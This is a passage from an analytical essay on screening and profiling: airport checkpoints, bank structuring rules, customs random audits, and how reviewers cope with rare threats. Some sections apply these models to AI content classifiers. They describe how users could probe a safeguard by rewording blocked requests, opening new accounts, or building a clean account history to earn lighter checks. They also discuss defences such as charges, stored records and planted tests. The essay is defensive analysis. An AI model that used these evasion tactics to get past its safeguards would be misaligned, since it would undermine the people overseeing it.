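If the attacker doesn't test, he has a 60% chance of facing the secondary check, where he succeeds 15% of the time, and a 40% chance of facing only the basic check, where he succeeds 80% of the time. His overall chance of success is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 41%, which is above his threshold, so he attacks.

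If the attacker tests first, he has a 60% chance of learning that the system flags him. He then knows that an attack would succeed only 15% of the time, and he gives up. Otherwise he learns that he is unflagged, attacks, and succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%. This is 9 points lower than if he had attacked without testing, because he no longer attempts the flagged attacks that would have beaten the secondary check.

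The result is correct, but it depends heavily on T. The table keeps the other numbers and assumes that the test costs nothing.

| Lowest chance of success the attacker accepts (T) | Chance of a successful attack without a test | With a test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 15% | 41% | 41% |
| Above 15%, up to 41% | 41% | 32% |
| Above 41%, up to 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

Without testing, an attacker in the third row would stay at home because a 41% chance of success is too low for him. Testing gives him a 40% chance of learning that his actual chance of success is 80%. Elsewhere in their paper, Martonosi and Barnett assume that T is equally likely to be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Under that assumption, free testing raises the average chance of a successful attack in this example from about 13% to 32%. Testing can discourage an attacker, as they say, but if T varies as they assume,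 it helps him more often.

Some attackers may not risk a test. They may fear that even an unarmed trip will draw attention, or they may want good odds for the whole plan before taking the first step. Martonosi and Barnett also warn that an attacker who gives up on aircraft may turn to an easier target.

Deterrence also increases the benefit of better screening, an effect that is more clearly good for the defender than the first. Suppose again that screening has a 35% chance of stopping an attack, as in the earlier rough guesses, and that T is spread evenly from 25% to 75%. An attempt then succeeds 65% of the time, and 80% of attackers find that acceptable, so the chance of a successful attack is 52%. If screening improves by 5 points, attempts succeed 60% of the time and only 70% of attackers will make one. The chance of a successful attack falls by 10 points, to 42%, because the improvement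 stops more attempts and also deters some attackers from trying.

### A group that keeps testing

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) makes the sceptics' case. It argues that a group can send unarmed members through the checkpoint until it finds one whom the profile doesn't flag, and then give that person the weapon. C is then zero for the person carrying the weapon, so p1 is the only protection left. In the worked example, the attack succeeds 80% of the time.

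Keeping the profile secret does not stop the group, because it only needs to see who gets searched. Chakrabarti and Strauss describe how security staff unpacked the hand luggage of Charles Simonyi, a senior Microsoft engineer, on every leg of a business trip until he realised that a label on his bags had singled him out.

A group needn't be large for this to work. If the system flags each member independently with probability C, the chance that at least one of n members goes unflagged is 1 − C^n. With C = 60%, that chance is 64% for two members and 92% for five, so the overall success rate is about 51% for two and 74% for five. Martonosi and Barnett object that the members may not be independent. If the police know that they are connected, or if they all buy tickets in the same odd way, the system may flag all of them or none, in which case sending more people doesn't help the group.

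Chakrabarti and Strauss went further and argued that choosing passengers for a secondary check by profile makes an airport less safe than choosing the same number at random. They assumed that the secondary check catches 75% of attackers, that the basic check catches 25%, and that the airport can give the secondary check to only 8% of passengers. If the airport chooses all 8% at random, it catches 29% of attackers. If it chooses 6% by profile and 2% at random, it catches 26% of attackers who know they don't fit the profile.

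They also simulated thousands of attacks with profiles of varying accuracy. After a member had passed four tests unflagged, the profile did worse than random selection, and after six it was useless. The profile's accuracy made little difference. But the simulation let the group replace every flagged member with a new recruit until someone passed, without counting the people or time this took. A real group would need a lot of both to get past an accurate profile, and each extra recruit might reveal the plan.

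The loss from a gamed profile is also much smaller than the gain from one that attackers haven't tested. On the same assumptions, a profile that flagged 60% of the attackers who hadn't tested it would catch 56% of them. Random selection would then catch more attackers overall only if more than nine in ten had tested the system successfully. This is a weaker defence of profiling than it sounds, because the attackers who test are probably the best organised, and an airport most needs to stop their attacks.

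Later models support a more qualified answer. In *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* (2013), Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues found that a well-designed system with a profile does at least as well as one without, even when attackers game it. This is partly true by definition, because a designer who expects a lot of gaming can rely less on the profile. An earlier model, in *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (2010) by Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan, is more useful as a warning. It covers the CAPPS arrangement, in which staff search flagged passengers by hand and everyone else goes through a machine. Profiling improved every measure only if the profile was good enough compared with the machine. With a very good machine, adding the profile could make every measure worse, including the detection of attackers.

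There is less evidence from actual attacks. The security writer Schneier, in *The Trouble with Airport Profiling*, says that the Chechen group that blew up two Russian airliners in 2004 chose women as bombers because Russian security checked women less thoroughly. If so, the group didn't need test flights, because any traveller could see that women were checked less.

### Split deposits and stolen cards

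American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. This threshold is public, so nobody needs to test for it, and people with something to hide have long split larger sums into smaller ones to avoid a report. The practice is common enough that Congress made it a crime in 1986, even when the money comes from a legal source.

One of the best-known offenders was Dennis Hastert, a former speaker of the House of Representatives, who was paying hush money. According to his 2015 indictment, he withdrew $50,000 in cash on 15 occasions, until bank staff asked him about it in 2012. He then made more than 100 withdrawals of less than $10,000 each, worth about $950,000 altogether. He had learned from the bank's question what to avoid, and he later pleaded guilty to that avoidance.

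Banks can catch this because they must add up a customer's cash transactions over a day, and their monitoring software checks for repeated amounts just below the threshold. A known rule can still be useful if a second rule flags attempts to avoid it. But cases like Hastert's can't show how often splitting works, because the people who did it successfully never appeared in court.

Splitting a large sum to avoid reports takes more work when the reporting threshold is lower. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) describes an order covering parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico. Until March 2027, certain businesses there, such as money transfer shops, must also report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. Someone with $50,000 needs only six transactions to stay under $10,000 but 51 to stay under $1,000.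 The lower threshold also means that businesses must report many ordinary customers.

Some politicians, by contrast, are trying to raise the national threshold. It hasn't changed in more than 50 years, and according to Orrick (2026), two members of Congress who want it raised told the Treasury that institutions filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025. An amendment from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) would set it at $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. That would spare many honest businesses from reports, but also let a person with $50,000 avoid one by splitting the money into two transactions.

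Card fraudsters have no published threshold, so they have to test to find out what triggers a flag. A thief with a batch of stolen card numbers will often try each one on a tiny purchase, partly to see which still work. Fraudsters also move to where the checks are weaker. When British shops replaced signatures with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s, fraud in shops fell, but fraud by phone and internet rose. Internet shopping was also growing quickly then, so not all of that rise came from fraudsters adapting.

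It is harder to know how fraudsters respond to a particular statistical model, because banks keep the models secret and can't count the frauds they never noticed. The statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand pointed out in a 2002 review of fraud detection that criminals change their methods once they learn how they are being caught, but that new criminals who haven't learned this keep arriving. A rule that experienced fraudsters have learned to evade is therefore still worth keeping, because it can catch the new ones.

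### Testing an AI safeguard

An AI company is in a much better position than an airport to keep people from learning what triggers a flag. An unarmed passenger who gets through a checkpoint without being searched has learned something useful and broken no law. But a user who gets an answer to a harmless question from Claude Fable 5 has learned almost nothing about how the classifier would treat a dangerous one. To test a classifier that judges content, the user usually has to send risky content or something close to it, and every failed test leaves a record of what the user was after.

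An AI safeguard is worse off than airport screening on nearly everything else. A group of hijackers loses at least one member when a test fails, while someone rewording a request loses a few seconds. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, so they know immediately that the attempt failed, and a developer using the API usually learns the category as well. The attacker also faces no risky second stage, because a dangerous request that gets through has already produced its answer. Attackers have so little to lose that T is close to zero, which corresponds to the top row of the table, where testing discourages nobody.

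New accounts make this worse. They serve the same purpose as the new recruits in Chakrabarti and Strauss's simulation, and creating an account costs far less than recruiting a person.

If each reworded request had an independent 1% chance of passing, 69 attempts would give the user even odds of getting one through, and 300 would give a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that detects a subject in one wording will usually detect it in many others. Martonosi and Barnett's point about connected terrorists also applies here. The more easily the company can link a user's requests, the less the user gains from later ones.

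Retrying is weak evidence of bad intent, though, because Anthropic advises users to edit a blocked message and try again, and most who do are harmless.

If someone does find a way past the classifier, the remaining protection is p1, as at the airport. For an AI model, p1 comes from the model's training to refuse and from anything else that stops the user from turning an answer into harm, such as a lack of skill or materials. OpenAI reported a large improvement in this basic layer in September 2026. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

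Suppose that a separate classifier flags 90% of these requests and that a flag always stops them (C = 90%, p2 = 100%). Both numbers are invented. The share of requests that get past both layers falls from 4.1% with the older model to 0.85% with Astra, a drop of only about three points. If attackers have learned to avoid the classifier, the share falls from 41% to 8.5%, so the basic layer matters most when the flag has failed. This arithmetic assumes that the two layers fail independently, which is optimistic, because a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other.

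Fallback adds protection only if the attacker needs something that the weaker model can't or won't provide. If an answer from Opus would do just as well, the flag achieves as little as the ones on September 11. This is the equivalent of p2 = p1.

### Making tests expensive

Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. It says it aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. In terms of the model, it is trying to raise T.

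The most direct way to discourage people from testing what triggers a flag is to charge for blocked requests. On Fable 5 and 5.1, and on Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic charges for requests that the classifier blocks before any output for biology, distillation or the development of large AI models. Requests blocked for cybersecurity before any output are free. Not charging in categories with more false flags is fair to honest users. But Anthropic also expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to be especially motivated to get around its safeguards, so the charge is missing where attackers have the clearest financial reason to keep trying.

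The charge is also small. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words), so a blocked request of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, costs two cents, and 100,000 of them cost $2,000. That would deter someone testing the system out of boredom, but hardly a criminal group or a foreign laboratory. However, charging requires a means of payment, which may help link one account to another.

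Keeping records probably gives more protection. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from other companies' platforms. It says it uses the data only for safety, logs every time a person looks at it, and almost always deletes it after 30 days. One purpose is to find attacks spread over many requests, none of which looks alarming by itself. Banks use the same defence against split deposits. But banks must keep many of their records for five years, and a patient attacker could spread tests of Anthropic's safeguards over more than a month. Businesses can also arrange for Anthropic to keep no data from Opus 5, so the rule doesn't cover every model worth attacking.

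Stored records are useful only if a system compares them. For Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' ability to take earlier conversations into account and broadened what its monitoring covers for users it considers high risk. Someone who splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces can no longer rely on starting a new chat for each one, though using a new account for each may still work unless the company can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

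OpenAI also tries to stop any method that testers find from working for long. It has a rapid-response team working around the clock on new reports, and it retests its safeguards against every method found in earlier rounds. An airport can't do much of this, because it never learns which of its unflagged passengers were flying to test the screening. If an AI company discovers one successful attack, it can search its records for others like it, as long as it still has those records.

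Neither company has given figures for how much testing these measures prevent. Charges and records should at least stop casual attempts, which are probably the most common.

Account trust signals are harder to judge. Anthropic introduced them on Opus 5 to block fewer legitimate requests, and presents them more as a help to honest users than as a deterrent. They could still make testing harder, because a stricter threshold for new or suspicious accounts would make a newly opened account less useful. OpenAI's tighter limits on higher-risk accounts may also make testing harder.

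Trust signals are vulnerable because they profile a person, and people can test a profile without doing anything harmful. Someone could spend months asking an AI model for help with spreadsheets and holiday plans, then send their first dangerous request from an account whose clean history earns it lighter checks. Buying or stealing an established account would be quicker. The classifier would still check the content of that request, but the more a good history relaxes the check, the more the safeguard resembles the airport system that Chakrabarti and Strauss set out to beat.

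## What does checking some cases at random add?

Random checks stop an attacker from being certain that an innocent-looking profile will get through, and they let the operator estimate how many harmful cases the screen misses. These two purposes require different designs. To keep attackers uncertain, the operator can check some people or places far more often than others, as long as nobody can rule out a check. To estimate misses, the operator needs a representative sample of the cases that the screen let through, and the sample must be very large if harm is rare.

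### Dividing a limited number of checks

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, a 2009 paper by the computer scientist William Press, examines how closely checks should follow risk. In his model, one person among N is the offender, and the authorities know each person's probability p of being that person. Press assumed that these probabilities are perfectly accurate, which favors profiling. The authorities check one person at a time, pick each person with some probability q, and keep no record of who has passed. Press thought airport checkpoints worked like this, since officers may search the same passenger on Monday and again on Thursday.

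If the offender has probability q of being the next person checked, finding them takes 1/q checks on average. The overall average adds this up over everyone who might be the offender:

average number of checks = sum of p / q over all N people

With uniform sampling, every q is 1/N and the sum is N. If the authorities check people in proportion to risk, every q equals p, each term is 1, and the sum is again N, so even perfect knowledge of everyone's risk gives no improvement over uniform sampling. The average is lowest when q is proportional to the square root of p, so that someone nine times as risky gets three times as many checks.

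Suppose one of 1,000 travellers is an offender, and each member of a group of 100 is nine times as likely to be the offender as each of the other 900. The offender is then equally likely to be in either group.

| How the authorities choose | Average checks if the offender is in the group of 100 | If in the group of 900 | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
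| By the square root of risk | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Riskiest first, nobody twice | about 50 | about 550 | about 300 |

Checking in proportion to risk finds an offender in the small group five times as fast, but it takes so much longer in the large group that the gain disappears. Schneier (2009), in *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*, quotes Press's explanation that the strategy "keeps retesting the same innocent individuals". The last row shows how much of this waste comes from keeping no record of who has been cleared. With such records, authorities would check the riskiest people first and still need fewer than half as many checks as under the square-root rule.

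### The attack that has to be stopped the first time

Press's measure counts the checks made until the offender is found, however many flights that takes. In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2012) objected that this is the wrong target for an airport. A bomber attacks only once, so the airport should minimise the chance that he escapes the check on the day he brings the bomb.

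Meng's example has 880 passengers, one of whom is the attacker, and enough staff to check 220. Forty passengers each have a 1% chance of being the attacker, 200 each have a 0.25% chance, and 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. If the airport checks the 220 riskiest, it misses 20 people from the middle group, who together account for 5% of the risk, and the whole bottom group, who account for 10%, so the attacker escapes 15% of the time. The table compares this with other ways of using the same 220 checks. Its last column covers a case Meng mentions but doesn't model, in which a group of attackers knows the rates and sends one of the people least likely to be checked.

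| How the airport chooses 220 people | Attacker escapes | Escapes if the group sends a low-risk member |
|---|---:|---:|
| The riskiest 220 | 15% | 100% |
| In proportion to risk (at most one check each) | 22% | 95% |
| By the square root of risk | 33.75% | 87.5% |
| Everyone equally | 75% | 75% |

On this measure, checking in proportion to risk is far better than uniform sampling. But UT Austin's public account of the result, *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010), said Press had concluded that racial profiling does no better than uniform random sampling at helping police catch terrorists. The mathematics supports that only for a long search with no records. There are good objections to racial profiling, as Meng himself says, but this one doesn't apply to a bomb at a checkpoint.

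Meng's calculation doesn't justify heavy profiling either, and he warns against using it that way. It depends on knowing each person's risk, and the last column shows how the results change when attackers adapt. Checking only the riskiest guarantees that 660 people will never be checked, so a group like the one in *Carnival Booth* can avoid checks by sending one of them. Uniform sampling gives up most of the profile's benefit, but anyone might be checked. With these numbers, checking the riskiest 220 is still the best of the four methods if fewer than 60% of attackers can send a low-risk member. Uniform sampling is best if more than about 77% can. In between, the square-root rule is best, although Press derived it for a different problem.

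Meng also worked out what happens if the offender has to pass several rounds of checks, with the same rates in every round. The best rates move towards uniform sampling as the rounds increase. In the 880-person example, his formula gives these:

| Rounds of checks | Checked each round: 40 riskiest | 200 in the middle | 640 least risky |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 49% | 40% | 19% |
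| 50 | 30% | 28% | 24% |

Uniform sampling would check everyone at a rate of 25%. Repeated checks already catch nearly all high-risk offenders. At a rate of 49%, a high-risk offender has about one chance in 800 of avoiding a check ten times in a row, so raising that rate would gain almost nothing. A low-risk offender checked at 19% still has a 13% chance of avoiding all ten, so spare checks are more useful there.

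The risk estimates never become worthless. Even after very many rounds, the offender's chance of escape under the best rates is about a third of what it is under uniform sampling. But both chances are tiny by then, and uniform sampling needs no information about anyone. The square-root rule does worse than uniform sampling from the fifteenth round onwards, because it checks the low-risk group at a rate of only 12.5%.

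Press and Meng disagree mainly about the kind of offender. Press's model suits repeat offenders, such as a courier who crosses a border every week, while Meng's suits someone who offends once, such as a bomber. AI companies face both kinds. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer has to be stopped on the first attempt, but a company has many chances to catch a long weapons project or a group that keeps using the same method to get past the classifier.

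In an AI safeguard, a first stage that uses little compute reads every request, so random checks would add nothing there. They would help at the accurate second stage, which has limited capacity and received about 5.5% of traffic in the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An operator could also send it a random 0.5% of the requests that the first stage had cleared, which would add less than a tenth to its work. This would give almost no protection against a single request that fooled the first stage, because the second stage would have only a one in 200 chance of reading it. But if someone used the same trick to get 200 requests past the first stage, there would be a 63% chance that the second stage read at least one of them.

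### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

Random selection also works for choosing which places to check, which avoids judging individuals. Police at Los Angeles airport don't have enough officers to watch every road into the airport or enough dogs to patrol every terminal. They used to alternate their checkpoints, a pattern that an observer could learn. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program that randomises the checkpoint schedule, and in November they extended it to the dog patrols. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how it works.

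ARMOR assumes that attackers watch the airport, learn how often police guard each road, and then choose the road that suits them best. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. Although attackers can learn how often each road is guarded, the police can still hide where the checkpoint will be on any given day.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows why the percentages should differ. Attackers would do three units of damage if they got through by the main road and one by a side road. Police have one checkpoint, which stops every attacker who reaches it. If police always guard the main road, attackers use the side road and do one unit of damage. If police toss a fair coin each morning to choose a road, attackers take the main road, get through half the time, and do 1.5 units on average, which is worse than with a fixed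 checkpoint. But if police guard the main road on three random days out of four, attackers do an average of 0.75 units by either road. Randomness helps here only because police guard the more important road more often.

The real program handles several types of attacker, from petty criminals to well-financed terrorists, and up to 784 ways of assigning dog teams to eight terminals. It also allows for traffic, since a suspect car is harder to spot on a busy road. Officers can override the schedule if they have new intelligence, but the program warns them when a change would make it much less random. The designers think people are bad at randomising, and cite psychological research to support this.

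In the designers' calculations, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored higher for protecting the airport than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. The score is built from payoffs that the designers and the police chose, and the program finds the schedule with the highest score. With the same number of teams, ARMOR's schedule can't score lower than an equal-probability schedule, because the program could have chosen that one. With half as many teams, it could have scored lower, but its higher score is little evidence of better protection unless the payoffs are about right.

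Police reported several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car, and a police chief told Congress that the airport had become safer. Pita and colleagues concede that this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody knows how many arrests the old alternating checkpoints would have produced, or whether any attacker watched the new ones and gave up.

### Estimating what the screen misses

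The invented screen in the first section caught 80 harmful cases and missed 20 among the 830 it didn't flag, a sensitivity of 80%. If 200 of the 830 had been harmful, the sensitivity would have been 29%, but the operator would have seen the same flags and the same 80 successes. The operator can't tell these situations apart by studying only the flagged cases. A thorough check of 100 random unflagged cases would distinguish them, because it would find two or three harmful cases in the first situation and about 24 in the second.

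Without a random sample, an operator can also mislead itself when it updates the screen. If it learns only from cases it flagged, the new version will flag more of the same kinds of cases the old version already caught.

The US Customs Service started taking random samples of travellers in 1995, under a programme called COMPEX. Inspectors normally searched a very small share of travellers, chosen from intelligence or on suspicion. Under COMPEX they also picked some at random for the same intensive inspection, about 33 a day at each large port of entry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the COMPEX estimates for fiscal year 2000 in *Customs and INS* (2001).

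| | Land borders | Airports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effectiveness of targeted inspections compared with random ones | 12.6 times | 15.6 times |
| Share of serious violations caught | 15.3% | 20.4% |

The inspectors were therefore very good at choosing whom to search, but about four in five serious violations still got past them because they searched so few people. If "effectiveness" means the hit rate, catching 20.4% of violations with searches 15.6 times as productive as random ones implies searching about 1.3% of travellers. An agency that published only the first row would look excellent despite missing most serious violations.

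GAO doubted the estimates because the samples weren't properly random. At Los Angeles airport, an inspector watching two queues said he always picked from the same one. At San Ysidro, a crossing near San Diego, COMPEX left out pedestrians and bus passengers, about a third of the travellers. GAO's staff also saw inspectors there give a randomly chosen vehicle only a brief look, apparently without the required interview and computer checks. Careless searches overlook violations, which makes the agency seem to miss fewer of them than it does. The biased choice of travellers could distort the estimates in either direction.

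The immigration service tried something similar on a smaller scale. Its large ports were supposed to inspect five randomly chosen travellers a day, but San Juan airport completed only 45% of its planned inspections in 1999. The service later ended the programme. Random inspections are easy for busy staff to skip because nearly all of them turn up nothing.

COMPEX continued, with changes. In the version GAO described in 2019, a computer picks random vehicles from those that officers have already cleared, and inspectors audit them thoroughly. To estimate how many violations got through, the agency multiplies the rate of major violations in these audits by the number of travellers whom officers didn't refer for a closer inspection. It then divides the violations that officers caught by the estimated total to get an interception rate, which it keeps secret.

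Even this method gives rough answers when violations are rare. Suppose officers catch 200 major violations and clear a million travellers, then audit 10,000 of those cleared and find five more violations. The best estimate is that they missed 500 violations, which gives an interception rate of 29%. But by chance they could easily have found two or eleven in the audit instead of five, so the 95% range for the interception rate runs from about 15% to 55%. The agency needs very large samples, or samples from several years, to know whether a new scanner has helped.

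Tax agencies have an easier task because errors on tax returns are common. The US Internal Revenue Service has audited random samples of returns for research since the 1960s, with gaps. In recent years it has sampled somewhat more than 10,000 individual returns a year. The agency samples more returns from groups it wants to study closely, such as the self-employed, and reweights the results to represent everyone. It uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and to update the formula that scores ordinary returns for audit. Researchers have also used them to study racial gaps in ordinary audits.

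These audits also show that a random check misses whatever the examiner can't detect. Auditors struggle to find cash income that nobody reported, so the agency raises its estimates to account for evasion that even the research audits missed. Random border searches have the same limit. If a full inspection can't uncover a hiding place, the COMPEX audit misses the violation too, and the estimate leaves it out.

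### Testers who bring the threat with them

An airport can't learn from random searches how often it misses bombs, because hardly any passengers carry one. Covert testers solve this by bringing imitation threats themselves. In 2015 a leak revealed that undercover investigators had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Seventy is far fewer than the number of passengers screened in a day, but because every tester carried something, it is enough to put the detection rate for those tests between 1% and 12%.

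However, the result applies only to the items and methods the testers chose. They knew a lot about checkpoints and may have been better at hiding things than most attackers. But attackers might also use methods that nobody on the test team thought of.

At land borders, the customs agency carried out 213 covert tests from 2013 to 2018, according to GAO. They covered forged documents, sniffer dogs, scanners, radiation detectors and biological threats. The agency treats the results as sensitive. GAO's complaint was that 135 of the tests went no further than a summary for the place concerned, so the agency couldn't see which weaknesses the crossings had in common. (Airports also insert fake threats into X-ray images, partly to keep screeners alert.)

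Customs also learns about misses when another agency catches someone with contraband who recently crossed the border. Staff can then review the inspection record and the video to see what the officers did. This reveals real failures, including ones no tester had imagined, but not how common they are.

### A random comparison that went wrong

Comparing flagged people with randomly chosen ones can also show whether a profile works at all. The Transportation Security Administration made this comparison for its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme. Officers watched queues and gave passengers points for each sign of stress, fear or deception. A passenger with enough points got a pat-down, a bag search and an informal conversation, which together took about 13 minutes. Officers called the police if the points reached a higher threshold or they found something such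 as a forged document.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) criticised the agency for introducing SPOT nationwide before establishing that it had a scientific basis. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost roughly $900 million.

The Department of Homeland Security's 2011 validation study compared 23,265 passengers whom officers at 43 airports had picked for their behaviour with 71,589 whom they had picked at random. It concluded that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on whether the outcome used was carrying forged documents, carrying seriously prohibited or illegal items, or being arrested.

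GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) concluded that the study couldn't show whether SPOT worked. The most damaging problem was how the study counted arrests. Passengers could be arrested only if officers called the police, which they did at the same number of points for everyone. Passengers picked for their behaviour already had enough points to be picked when the search began, while those picked at random had few or none, so the behaviour group needed fewer additional points to trigger a call. Part of the difference in arrests between the groups therefore came from the scoring rules, regardless of what the passengers were carrying.

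The officers also knew which passengers they had picked at random, and may have searched them less carefully because they expected to find nothing. GAO found that every arrested passenger in the random group had forged documents or prohibited items, whereas most of those arrested in the behaviour group were arrested for something else, such as an outstanding warrant or being drunk. Police were unlikely to discover a warrant unless they were called.

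Timing also weakened the comparison. The department had too few randomly selected passengers, so it added 18 airports more than seven months into the study. As a result, 61% of the random searches took place from July to September 2010, against 33% of the behaviour searches. Summer travellers differ from winter ones, and the study couldn't separate that difference from the effect of SPOT. The airports weren't a random sample either, because local managers had volunteered them. Those managers also decided when and where to do the random searches.

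Most of this was avoidable. One of the study's outside advisers suggested having some officers choose the passengers and others search them. GAO suggested calling the police for passengers in either group only when the search turned up a serious item. The department defended its work and rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the programme's funding.

Even a sound study would have left two questions open. Forged passports and old warrants are poor proxies for an intention to attack a plane, so finding many of them doesn't show that SPOT would detect that intention. The multiple of 52 is also little guide to how many high-risk passengers SPOT would miss. Officers referred 247,630 passengers from 2006 to October 2010, at airports that by 2012 were handling some 650 million passengers a year, which is very roughly one referral per 10,000 passengers. At that rate, a method 52 times better than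 chance would catch about one high-risk passenger in 200.

### The limit of random review for an AI safeguard

An AI company could copy COMPEX by having reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If they read 100,000 and find no serious harm, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 100,000 unflagged conversations are seriously harmful. If a share r is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − r)^n, which for n = 100,000 falls to 5% when r is about 3 in 100,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3/n.

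The empty sample rules out only rates above three in 100,000. That is 30 times the base rate in the earlier example, where 10 requests out of 10 million, or one in a million, came from people trying to build a weapon. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works. If someone had switched it off and all 10 requests had got through, a random 1% of the traffic would still have contained none of them about 90% of the time. With a classifier that caught 99% of them, the chance of finding none would be 99.9%.

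A larger sample isn't a practical solution. To show that the classifier catches at least 90% of harmful requests, reviewers would have to show that no more than one unflagged request in 10 million is harmful. By the rule of three, they would need to complete 30 million reviews without finding a harmful request, which is three times all the traffic in the example. Reading even 100,000 conversations at a minute each would take about 1,700 hours, and nearly all of what they read would be other people's private business. The company could have another AI model do the reviews, but that model would also flag some harmless requests and miss an unknown number of harmful ones.

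Random review works much better for common kinds of misuse. If one unflagged conversation in 1,000 contains an attempted scam, a sample of 100,000 will find about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The sample will also show reviewers types of scam that the classifier wasn't designed to detect.

For rarer harms, the company could follow the tax agency and sample some groups more heavily, starting with requests that scored just below the threshold. In the example, the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged requests is 100,000 requests. If that group contained half of the harmful requests the classifier missed, reading all of it would find that half, while a random sample of the same size would find about 1%. But the most worrying misses may be harmful requests disguised so well that the classifier scored them as harmless, and those are no more likely to be near the threshold than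 ordinary harmless requests are.

The remaining option is to plant test cases, which works however rare real attackers are. If testers send 1,000 harmful requests through the live system and it misses 10, the miss rate for requests of that kind is about 1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. As with covert tests at airports, the result depends on which attacks the testers think of, so they need to keep adding cases from real attacks, outside researchers and people paid to break the system. They should also withhold some cases from whoever trains the classifier, or the score will improve without the protection improving.

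Planted requests show how often the system fails against known methods, while red-teaming like that of Cunningham and colleagues shows how hard it is to find a new method that works. An operator needs both, because a classifier could catch 99% of ordinary attempts and still miss every attempt that uses one particular trick.

In 2024 Anthropic also presented Clio, a tool for studying traffic beyond what its classifiers flag. An AI model summarises conversations and groups them by subject, so that staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. When Anthropic compared these groups with its classifiers' flags, it found that the classifiers had sometimes missed forbidden content in translation requests, which reviewing flagged cases alone would not have revealed. But Clio leaves out very small groups to protect privacy, so it is better at finding a failure that affects thousands of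 conversations than at finding a single person asking about a pathogen.

The company may have to rely on someone else to notice that person. If the police or another laboratory report a suspect, staff can search the stored conversations, as customs officers go back to the video, and find out how the requests got through. Anthropic almost always deletes these records after 30 days, so the report would have to come quickly.

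## What happens to reviewers when most flags are false?

People miss a target more often when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It matters for screening because the share of harmful cases in a reviewer's queue of flags equals the screen's precision. Precision was between 2% and 10% for the bank alerts in Redhead's interviews, if an alert that led to a report counts as correct, and one in 500 in the earlier AI example.

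Alert fatigue is the usual term at banks and software companies for a decline in reviewers' care or accuracy when nearly all flags prove false. Despite the name, a well-rested reviewer who has learned to expect harmless cases can make the same mistakes as a tired one.

### Rare targets in experiments

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among overlapping, half-transparent objects in imitation airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

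In 2013, Wolfe and other colleagues reported a similar test of 125 newly trained American airport screeners, done as part of the screeners' final evaluation. The screeners searched five blocks of simulated bags. At most 5% of the bags contained a threat, except in the fourth block, where half did. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fourth and fifth blocks than in the first three. But they were told whether their answers were right only in the fourth block, so the comparison can't separate the effect of common threats from the effect of feedback.

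Experience doesn't seem to protect people either. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) compared people who check identity cards for a living with untrained people. Participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, with one photograph in each pair on a card, and decided whether both showed the same person. Both groups accepted more of the impostors when only one card in ten belonged to someone else, and rejected more of the genuine cards when nine in ten did. Tiredness can't explain this difference, because everyone judged the same number of cards. The first experiment had just 24 professionals, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience, but two further experiments found none either.

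The rarity of each kind of threat also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million bag searches in a phone game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of the rarest ones. A reviewer of AI accounts who is good at spotting scams may therefore miss the one person in the queue asking about a pathogen.

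### Why reviewers miss more

This happens partly because people stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing, and partly because they demand stronger evidence before calling something a threat. Psychologists call the second effect a criterion shift, and it has a simple mathematical form.

Suppose each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. For harmless cases the impression averages 0, for harmful ones it averages d, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer calls a case harmful if the impression is stronger than some criterion k. If b is the share of cases in the queue that are harmful, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is:

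k = d/2 + (1/d) × ln((1 − b)/b)

As b falls, k rises. The table uses d = 3, which makes the first row match the 2005 experiment.

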